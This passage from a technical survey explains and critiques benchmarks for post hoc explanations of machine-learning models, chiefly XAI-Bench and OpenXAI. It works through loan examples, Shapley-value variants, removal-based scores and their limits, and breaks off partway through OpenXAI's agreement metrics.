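# Benchmarks for post hoc explanations of AI models: what BAGEL, OpenXAI, XAI-Bench and the counterfactual benchmarks measure, and their limits

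## What post hoc explanations are and what a benchmark of them needs

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction that a separate method produces after training. Anyone can read a short list of rules or a small linear formula and see how it arrives at its output, but this isn't possible with a neural network that has millions of parameters. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such opaque models, and the people affected and the engineers who maintain the models have reason to ask what a particular decision was based on. Over the past decade researchers have published dozens of methods for explaining these decisions. Because the explanations can conflict even for the same model and input, other researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of data, models and scoring rules for comparing explanation methods under equal conditions.

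### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model takes three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands, debt in thousands, and years in the current job. It computes the score

$$0.02 \times \text{income} - 0.04 \times \text{debt} + 0.05 \times \text{years}$$

and approves the loan if the score exceeds 0.25. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and two years in her job scores −0.1, and the lender turns her down. Nobody needs a separate method to explain so short a formula, which makes it a good place to see what the methods return.

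A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction. Here the numbers might be −0.3 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.2 for years in the job, meaning that all three pulled her score below that of an average applicant and debt lowered it the most.

A rationale selects part of the input without scoring it, such as "income and debt". Rationales are more useful for long inputs than for a table with three columns. If the applicant had written a letter, the rationale might be the words "missed two payments". In a network of bank accounts, it might be a few accounts and the transfers between them. Rationales and attributions are not sharply distinct, because keeping only the top-scoring features turns an attribution into a rationale. Papers on graph models call graded importance scores a soft mask and a yes-or-no selection a hard mask.

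A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different, desired output. The same applicant with a debt of 11 would score 0.26 and get her loan. So would she with an income of 48. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, a benchmark for this family of explanations, write the search for the smallest sufficient change δ to an input x as

$$\min_{\delta \in A} \; c(x,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) > \theta$$

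where f is the model, θ the threshold for approval, c a measure of how costly the change is, and A the set of changes anyone may propose (her age and sex, for instance, stay as they are). Whether paying off 9 thousand of debt is a smaller change than earning 18 thousand more depends entirely on c. From the attribution the applicant learns that debt counted most against her; only from the counterfactual does she learn how much of it to pay off.

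These groups of methods, each with its own kind of output, are explanation families. Another family, concept-based methods, describes a prediction through ideas such as "unstable employment" that need not be columns in the table. None of the benchmarks listed below covers these methods.

### How attribution methods obtain their numbers

The plain gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, takes the least compute of any attribution. It measures how fast the output changes when one feature alone changes slightly. For the loan formula, the gradients are just the weights, 0.02, −0.04 and 0.05, so they are the same for every applicant. They also depend on the units. Years in the job has the largest weight only because one year is a bigger step than one thousand of income. Gradient x Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives 0.6, −0.8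 and 0.1.

Both methods go wrong where a model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example: an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

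$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at x and at x′. In practice, the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

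The method measures each feature's contribution relative to a reference input x′, the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that blaming a cause always involves a comparison with its absence, and for images they take a black picture as the natural way to represent absence. A loan table has no obvious equivalent. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 10 and six years in the job, and so scores 0.8. The refused applicant's attributions then depend on the baseline as follows.

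| Method | Income (30) | Debt (20) | Years in job (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline average applicant | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| SHAP, if the features are independent | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Her income helped her compared with having none and hurt her compared with the average, and neither number is an error. In models where features interact, changing the baseline can also move credit from one feature to another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, at an input where both equal 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the second feature all of it with a baseline of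 (1, 0).

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs and needs no derivatives. LIME represents the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes thousands of copies with random parts missing. It runs the model on every copy and weights each result by how close the copy is to the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results, limited to a few parts, and the formula's coefficients are the attribution. The fit is poor when the parts or a linear formula can't capture how the model behaves. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone doesn't depend on whether any particular patch is present.

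SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. With d features in the set N, and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S are present, it is

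$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature i adds to the group S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. In the multiplication example with baseline (0, 0), the first feature adds nothing and the second adds the whole product, so each gets half the product on average.

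That result happens to match Integrated Gradients, but the two methods can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model that outputs the smaller of two features, at the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients credits only the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley values are one half each. They call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

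An exact Shapley computation takes an output for every subset of features, over a million subsets for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut in LIME's own procedure. If the weight of an altered copy with s of its d features present is

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

then the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, runs this regression on a sample of copies. SHAP's counterpart to the baseline is the model's average prediction over the data, and for a linear model with independent features each attribution reduces to the weight times the feature's distance from its mean.

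Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the prediction, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not specify v(S). Most models cannot accept missing features, so computing v(S) requires a rule for removing them. This rule is called the removal operation, and the usual choices are to delete the feature, add noise to it, replace it with a fixed value, or replace it with a value drawn from the data.

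*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark XAI-Bench, compares two ways to draw a missing value from the data. A matching draw uses cases that match the applicant in her remaining features, while an independent draw ignores those features. Suppose the loan table also had a postcode column that the model ignores but that is correlated with income. Under the matching draw, knowing the postcode changes the expected income and therefore the expected score, so the postcode gets credit for the decision, whereas under the independent draw it gets zero. The paper recommends the independent draw for explaining why a model refused a loan. However, this draw can produce applicants who could not exist, and the model's output on them means little.

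### What a benchmark measures against

People can't label correct explanations the way they label photographs for an image recognition benchmark. They can see what a photograph shows, but to mark the pixels that a network relied on, they would already need the knowledge of its inner workings that the explanation is supposed to supply. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that take graphs (nodes joined by edges) as input, calls this the "lack of true explanations".

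People cannot reliably judge an explanation method just by looking at its explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) observes that when an explanation looks strange, a person cannot tell whether the method failed or the model itself behaves strangely. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that every empirical test they could think of confused these two faults with a third, the side effects of altering the input, so they derived their method from axioms instead. Axioms can rule out a method, but measurements are needed to show how well the remaining methods describe a given network.

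The routine parts of a benchmark are datasets, trained models, implementations of the explanation methods and code for the scores, all of which *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides. Keeping these fixed matters because explanations depend on the model. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) warn in *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods, that apparent progress in the methods can come from different data splits, preprocessing or models. The hard part is choosing a standard to judge explanations by, since there is no list of correct explanations to compare them with.

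One way to get correct attributions to compare explanations against is to generate synthetic data from a known probability distribution. XAI-Bench does this, which makes it possible to compute exactly what a model would output on average with any features missing, and from that the exact Shapley values. Another way is to use a model simple enough to interpret directly and compare the attributions with its parameters, as OpenXAI does with the coefficients of logistic regression. Both methods give exact answers, but in easier settings than the ones where people want explanations.

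For a large network on real data, benchmarks most often test an explanation by removing features and measuring how the prediction changes. If the explanation names the right features, the prediction should change a lot when those are removed and little when the others are. A more direct test is to plant a known cause. Rathee and colleagues pick nodes that a model misclassifies, add edges linking them to training nodes that share their true label, retrain the model, and check whether explanations of the corrected predictions contain the added edges. The reliability of this test depends on how strong the evidence is that the retrained model uses those edges.

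A benchmark can also use human judgment as its standard. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text, compares models' rationales with the passages that human annotators marked as evidence. Only counterfactual explanations can be tested directly, by running the changed input through the model and checking whether the outcome changes. More than one change may pass this test, so counterfactual benchmarks also measure how large and how realistic each change is.

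| Benchmark | Introduced by | Year | Data type | Explanation family | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | Text | Rationales, some with graded scores | Human judgement; response to deleted words |
| XAI-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 2021 | Synthetic tables | Attributions | Known data distribution |
| CARLA | Pawelczyk and colleagues | 2021 | Tables | Counterfactuals | Change of outcome; cost of the change |
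| OpenXAI | Agarwal and colleagues | 2022 | Real and synthetic tables | Attributions | Model coefficients; response to noise |
| BAGEL | Rathee and colleagues | 2022 | Graphs | Attributions and rationales | Response to removal; planted edges; human judgement |
| CEL | Furman and colleagues | 2026 | Tables | Counterfactuals | Change of outcome; distance; likelihood under the data |

### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

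Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Agreement with human rationales is how much the explanation overlaps with the evidence people marked. When a model is right for a reason no person would give, a faithful explanation will disagree with the human rationale. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word predicted the class well despite having nothing to do with religion.

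An annotator would have marked remarks about God or scripture. An explanation that names "Posting" would score badly against those marks, even though it shows what is wrong with the classifier. A worse method that always highlighted religious words would score well and hide the fault. DeYoung and colleagues therefore score faithfulness separately from agreement with people, and note that such agreement does not establish that the model relied on the passages in question. Rathee and colleagues treat human agreement as a test of whether the model is right for the right reasons. That test works only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise a low score may be due to the explanation method rather than the model.

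### The same words for different measurements

"Plausibility" means agreement with human rationales in papers on text and graphs, but in papers on counterfactuals it means how likely the changed input is under the data distribution (distributional plausibility). For example, a counterfactual applicant aged 25 with thirty years in her job would have almost no distributional plausibility, even if annotators agreed with the reasons given for her refusal.

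BAGEL measures "sparsity" as the entropy of the importance scores, which is zero if all the weight lies on one feature and log 8 if it is spread evenly over eight. CEL measures it as the share of features that the counterfactual changes. Low values mean a sparse explanation in both, but the scales differ. BAGEL uses "correctness" only for recovering the planted edges, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues describe faithfulness in general as "technical correctness".

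The meaning of "faithfulness" varies most. In XAI-Bench, it is the correlation between the attributions and the change in output when each feature is removed in turn. OpenXAI uses the word for eight metrics, some of which compare attributions with known answers while others measure the response to noise. In BAGEL, it covers both whether the explanation alone is enough to reproduce the model's prediction and the effect of removing the explanation from the graph. A method can therefore count as faithful in one benchmark because of a measurement that another doesn't include.

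## Exact scores from a known data distribution: XAI-Bench

Shapley values, and most scores that rely on removing features, require the model's average output when only some of the features are known. In the loan table, this could be the average score of applicants with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, whatever their time in the job. A lender with ten thousand records might find a handful of applicants who match on both features, but none if there were ten features to match. True Shapley values need such an average for every subset of the features. Liu and colleagues point out that estimates of these averages from real data can be very poor where the data are thin, so a score built from many of them is likely to include some bad ones. They therefore use synthetic tables with known distributions.

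### How XAI-Bench generates a table

The main type of table comes from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several features at once. Its parameters are a mean for each feature, collected in μ, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Gaussians are convenient here because fixing some of the features leaves another Gaussian for the rest. If the features in group 2 are known and those in group 1 are not, the unknown features have the mean and covariance

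$$\mu^* = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

The paper has a plus sign in the second formula, which is a misprint, since knowing some features of a Gaussian never makes the others more uncertain. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formulas give x₁ a mean of ρx₂ and a variance of 1 − ρ² once x₂ is known. So if ρ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, x₁ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75.

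For a linear model, the average output is the output at these expected values. This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, so XAI-Bench draws samples from the conditional distribution and averages the model's outputs. The distribution is exact, but the averages have some sampling error, which more samples reduce.

In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues set every mean to 0, every variance to 1 and the correlation between every pair of features to the same value, ρ. Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 makes the features harder to tell apart without changing the other settings. The library also offers mixtures of Gaussians and multinomial features (counts that add up to a fixed total), whose conditional distributions have known formulas too.

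The label that the model learns to predict comes from one of four functions. In the version with five features they are:

- linear: a weighted sum of the features, with the whole numbers from 0 to 4 as weights, so that one feature has no effect;
- piecewise constant: a sum of step functions of the first three features (the first, for instance, adds 1 if it is zero or more and −1 otherwise);
- nonlinear additive: sin(x₁) + |x₂| + x₃² + exp(x₄), with no effect from x₅;
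- piecewise linear: a weighted sum whose weights reverse their order when the features add up to zero or less.

Liu and colleagues rescale the labels to mean 0 and variance 1, train a model on 1,000 rows and explain its predictions on 100 others. They compute the scores from the trained model's outputs, not the label function, so the scores remain valid even if the model has learned a different function. *XAI-Units* (2025), a later benchmark, pairs each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model instead of training one.

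### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Even with a known distribution, the matching draw and the independent draw give different Shapley values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the values from the matching draw observational and those from the independent draw interventional. Take two standard Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5, a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the input (1, 1). The average outputs differ in only one case:

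| Known features | Average output, observational | Average output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the observational averages, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after x₂, so it averages 0.75. The model ignores x₂, but x₂ still adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.25. With the interventional averages, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the values are 1 and 0. The gap between the two methods widens as the correlation rises. At ρ = 0.9, the observational values are 0.55 and 0.45, almost an even split, although x₁ alone determines the output.

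Chen and colleagues call the interventional values "true to the model", because only features that the model uses get credit, and the observational values "true to the data", because features that carry the same information share the credit. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and give an experiment to support each option.

As their example for interventional Shapley values, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their means, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because each feature's interventional value equals the amount the output changes when that feature is set to its mean.

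An experiment supporting the observational approach used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing which genes to test next has little interest in which of several equivalent genes one model happened to keep.

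A drawback of observational Shapley values is that they can give credit to columns the model ignores. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), a linear model of diabetes ignored seven of its ten variables, and observational values gave some credit to all seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that this can be useful, since a model that leaves out a sensitive attribute may still depend on it through correlated columns. When they explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index, observational values gave the index credit because it correlated with features such as waist circumference. They add that a plain correlation analysis would also find such proxies.

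The reason for a correlation can also matter. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) finds that, in linear models with two features, causal values equal the interventional ones if a common cause makes the features correlated, but the observational ones if each feature influences the other. XAI-Bench specifies a correlation without a cause, so it cannot supply causal values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between observational and interventional values "a source of controversy". Liu and colleagues implement both draws and follow Chen and colleagues on when to use each, but their definitions use the observational draw.

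### Five ways to score an attribution

XAI-Bench's faithfulness score removes one feature at a time. For each feature i it takes the size of the change in the expected output,

$$\Delta_i = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid \text{all features except } i] - f(x)\,\big|$$

and then computes the Pearson correlation between these changes and the weights in the attribution. A score of 1 means that the weights rise and fall in exact proportion to the changes. In the two-feature example the changes are 0.5 and 0, and both sets of Shapley values score 1, because a correlation over two points can only be 1 or −1. With more features the scores can differ. The weights need to lose their signs before the comparison. The refused applicant's correct attributions of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 would otherwise score −1 against changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

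Monotonicity adds features instead of removing them, starting with none known and going from the largest weight to the smallest. It measures how far each addition moves the expected output. Liu and colleagues describe the score as the share of steps at which a feature moves the output more than the next one does, although their printed formula reverses the inequality. In the example, adding x₁ and then x₂ moves the output by 1 and then by 0, which is the right pattern. Adding x₂ first moves it by 0.5 each time.

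The score that the paper calls GT-Shapley is the correlation between the explanation's weights and the true Shapley values, computed over all subsets of features. The other scores evaluate each feature in one context, either with all the others present or at one place in a sequence. Shapley values average a feature's effect over every context, and Liu and colleagues consider this more reliable for highly nonlinear models.

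Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It treats the attribution w as a prediction of how the output will respond to a change I in the input, and measures the mean squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}w - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

To compute infidelity, XAI-Bench replaces features with their conditional expectations plus Gaussian noise. Lower scores are better. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 0) predict every change in the model's output perfectly, so their infidelity is 0. If the changes to the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the weights (0.75, 0.25) have an infidelity of 0.125. The interventional answer therefore scores better on infidelity here, although the observational form of GT-Shapley uses (0.75, 0.25) as the ground truth.

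Yeh and colleagues prove that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes one chooses. For tiny changes to single features, it is the gradient. For random subsets of features, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, multiplying each feature's attribution by the feature's value gives the Shapley values. The multiplication is needed because infidelity is calculated from rates of change per unit of the feature, while SHAP returns contributions. If the input had been (2, 2), the interventional Shapley values would be 2 and 0, and their infidelity under the same noise would be 1, although they are correct. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing rates and contributions separately, but XAI-Bench ranks all its methods on a single infidelity scale.

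### Removing features and retraining the model

The fifth score, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), addresses a general weakness of removal tests. A model that was not trained on inputs with missing features may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, whichever features are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

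ROAR therefore removes the features that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and the test data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more features are removed, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information. When they ranked the useless features first, accuracy still dropped quickly without retraining, so the ranking seemed informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and ROAR began removing the useful ones. On photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings.

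Retraining also limits what the score can show, because the retrained model is not the one being explained. If another feature contains the same information as the removed one, the new model can use it instead. In the two-feature example with x₁ as the label, a model retrained without x₁ can still use x₂ to account for 25% of the variation in the label. At a correlation of 0.99 it can account for 98%, so removing x₁, the feature that a correct explanation ranks first, would appear to remove almost no information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the features containing the same information are removed.

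Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a ROAR score can improve while the explanation becomes less informative about the model. Their smallest example has two independent binary features, and the label equals the first. The original attribution marks whichever feature the model relies on. Replacing it with one that always marks the first feature improves the score, because ROAR now always removes the feature that determines the label, but the new attribution is the same for every model. On photographs, blurring the attributions with a standard filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The two-feature example applies directly to a table with five columns, though blurring matters little there.

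XAI-Bench replaces each removed feature with its expected value given the remaining features, and retrains the model for each number of features removed. Liu and colleagues say they report the area under the resulting curve, but their appendix defines the score as the fraction of steps that are in order, much like monotonicity.

### The ranking changes with the score

Liu and colleagues applied these scores to SHAP, LIME, four other methods and a set of random weights. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features. MAPLE selects similar training cases and relevant features, and explains the prediction from those. L2X selects the features that carry the most information about the output. breakDown splits a prediction into contributions step by step, taking the feature with the largest effect each time. The results below are for a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural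 network, trained on nonlinear additive data with ρ = 0.5.

| Score | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.562 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.329 |
| Correlation with true Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 | −0.127 |
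| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.126 |

SHAPR is best on three of the five scores and breakDown is worst on three, but breakDown has the highest monotonicity. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greedy choice of features, which resembles the order that scores well on monotonicity. However, monotonicity hardly separates good attributions from random ones in this setting. Random weights score 0.525 against breakDown's 0.562, while repeated trials of each vary by about 0.02. All seven methods fall within 0.05 of one another, and with five features there are only four steps to check for each input.

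L2X is second best on infidelity even though its weights have no correlation with the true Shapley values. Infidelity is a squared error, so it depends on the overall size of the weights, which correlation ignores. A method with small weights can therefore get the pattern wrong and still have a small error. L2X was also at a disadvantage because it had 1,000 training samples here, compared with a million originally.

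SHAPR's lead over SHAP on the Shapley correlation, 0.930 against 0.810, depends on which kind of Shapley value is the standard. XAI-Bench uses observational values, which are what SHAPR estimates. Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, note that most implementations of SHAP still assume independent features, which brings them closer to the interventional values. Suppose the two-feature model also used a third, independent feature with a weight of 0.1, and that this feature equals 1 too. The observational values would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0.1, and the interventional ones 1, 0 and 0.1. A method that returned the interventional values exactly would have a correlation of only 0.95 with the observational standard. That standard ranks the second feature, which the model ignores, above the third, which it uses. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend interventional values for explaining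 a refused loan, so in that case the higher score would go to the less suitable explanation.

### What happens as features become more correlated

On the linear data, most methods score above 0.9 on faithfulness when the features are independent. Scores generally fall as ρ rises, and LIME's falls by as much as 90% by ρ = 0.99. MAPLE holds up better on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data, but does much worse when the model is a decision tree instead of a neural network. When the model is a linear regression, most methods still do well at ρ = 0.75.

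Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) reran XAI-Bench with five methods for a July conference talk and also found that MAPLE did better than the Shapley-based methods when features were highly correlated. They report that correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did, and that adding features worsened the scores, especially LIME's. They also report that a reliable comparison requires several random seeds.

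Part of the fall comes from the metric rather than from worse explanations. In the two-feature example at ρ = 0.99, removing x₁ changes the expected output by only 0.01, because x₂ supplies nearly the same information. The output changes that the faithfulness score compares with the weights therefore depend on ρ. For a fixed linear model, the interventional attributions do not depend on ρ, so any fall in their score comes from those output changes. A user who wants to know how the model treats correlated inputs would need to repeat the test with the interventional draw before concluding that the method is at fault.

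### Simulated wine and forest fires

Liu and colleagues also imitated real datasets. They took a dataset of 4,898 wines with 11 measured properties and a quality rating, and drew artificial wines from a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix as those properties. They rated each artificial wine with a nearest-neighbour model, which bases the rating on the most similar real wines. They did the same with a dataset on forest fires that has 12 features and the area burned as its label.

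Liu and colleagues compared the copies with the originals using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For wine, the divergence averaged 0.20 across the features and was 0.23 for the labels. For forest fires, the values were 0.17 and 0.15. They call this a good fit. However, the feature averages are calculated one column at a time, and the covariance matrix preserves only linear relations between columns. If two properties of wine are related in some other way, such as by a threshold, the Gaussian copy loses the relation and the divergence does not show the loss.

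A second check compared how each method explained two sets of models, one trained on the real wines and the other on the artificial ones, when both made predictions for the same real wines. The mean squared difference between the explanations ranged from 0.009 to 0.052 for SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, compared with 1.988 for random weights. The random baseline is easy to beat, because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an expected squared difference of 2 regardless of the data. L2X's difference was under 0.001, but its weights add up to only 1 across eleven features, which left little room for a large difference.

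The rankings differ again on these tables, where the model is a decision tree. On the wine data, SHAPR has the highest correlation with the true Shapley values, 0.945, but the lowest ROAR score, 0.549, which is below the 0.698 for random weights. MAPLE has the best ROAR score, 0.818, but a faithfulness score of only 0.034. breakDown, which had the highest monotonicity on the nonlinear additive data, has the lowest here. On the forest-fire data, which Liu and colleagues tested without SHAPR, SHAP has the best result on three scores, LIME on monotonicity and MAPLE on ROAR.

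### The price of a known answer

Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, and each subset needs an average over many samples for every prediction explained. Alkhonini and Fkih put the practical limit for exact methods at ten features. Liu and colleagues computed true Shapley values for 11 and 12 features, so the limit depends partly on the available computing power, but no amount would be enough for the hundreds of columns in a large commercial table. For linear models with Gaussian features, Chen and colleagues found a way to do the work on subsets once and reuse it for every input, but that work still grows exponentially with the number of features.

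Exact scores also require a distribution with known conditional formulas, and real tables rarely have one. A loan file, for example, mixes amounts, categories, dates and blanks, and its columns obey rules, such as that years worked cannot exceed age. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, 2024), another benchmark for tables, objects that synthetic data may not represent real cases accurately. Liu and colleagues concede that there is "almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real-world datasets". They recommend using the library to develop methods and find their failures, then testing the methods with people on real data. *BEExAI* and OpenXAI both include real tables, but the distributions behind them are unknown.

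All five scores take one number per feature as input. L2X instead returns a rationale, a selection of the k most important features, so Liu and colleagues ran it for every possible k and combined the selections into weights to score it. A counterfactual explanation has no natural conversion of this kind, because saying that a debt of 11 would have been enough does not assign a weight to income.

Using Shapley values as the correct answer favors methods that estimate them over methods with other aims. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) questions whether they suit this role for models that are not sums of separate effects. One example is a model that multiplies independent features with mean 0. Unless every feature is known, the average output is 0, so each feature gets an equal share of the product. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output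 is 1 and each gets 0.5. Yet raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising the first by 0.1 adds only 1%. Three of XAI-Bench's four label functions are sums of separate effects, so its data rarely raise this problem.

Explanations can also be scored against standards other than Shapley values. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested methods including LIME, SHAP, SHAPR and MAPLE on models that are sums of terms, and derived the correct contributions from each model's terms.

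## Model coefficients and small perturbations as the standard: OpenXAI

Real tabular data rarely comes with a known distribution, so a benchmark that uses it needs another source of correct answers. In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues take the answers from the model itself. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, and they treat the coefficients as the ground-truth explanation. A neural network has no such coefficients, so they add a little noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction moves. Both standards mainly measure the model's sensitivity to small changes, and this largely decides which methods score well.

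### Eight tables and sixteen models

OpenXAI contains seven real tables and one synthetic table whose labels follow a planted rule. On each table, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so each logistic regression coefficient gives the effect of moving a feature across its whole range. This makes the coefficients of features such as income and years in a job comparable.

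| Table | Rows | Features | What the models predict | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | Artificial label | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Repayment of a home equity credit line | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Adult Income | 45,222 | 13 | Income above $50,000 | 83.3% | 84.6% |
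| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | Violent crime after release on bail | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | Financial distress within two years | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 768 | 8 | Diabetes | 69.5% | 77.9% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 3,658 | 15 | Heart disease | 80.2% | 80.9% |

Some of these models are weak. On the German Credit and Framingham tables, both models are less accurate than a rule that always predicts the more common class. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, and about 85% of those in Framingham did not develop heart disease. One likely cause is that Agarwal and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training and rejected versions of a model that predicted the common class too often. Low accuracy doesn't show that the models learned nothing, since a lender might accept it in order to catch more bad risks. An explanation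 can also be faithful to a poor model. But the German Credit results describe how the methods behave on models that a lender might never use.

The benchmark runs six attribution methods and a random baseline on up to 1,000 test rows per table. The methods are plain gradients, Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and here it uses 500. OpenXAI's version of LIME uses 1,000 noisy copies instead of copies with missing parts, so its attributions are slopes.

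### Agreement with the coefficients

Six metrics compare an explanation with the coefficients. Four of them look only at the K most important features in each:

- feature agreement is the share of the top K features that the two lists have in common;
- rank agreement counts only those common features that hold the same rank in both lists;
- sign agreement counts only those with the same sign;
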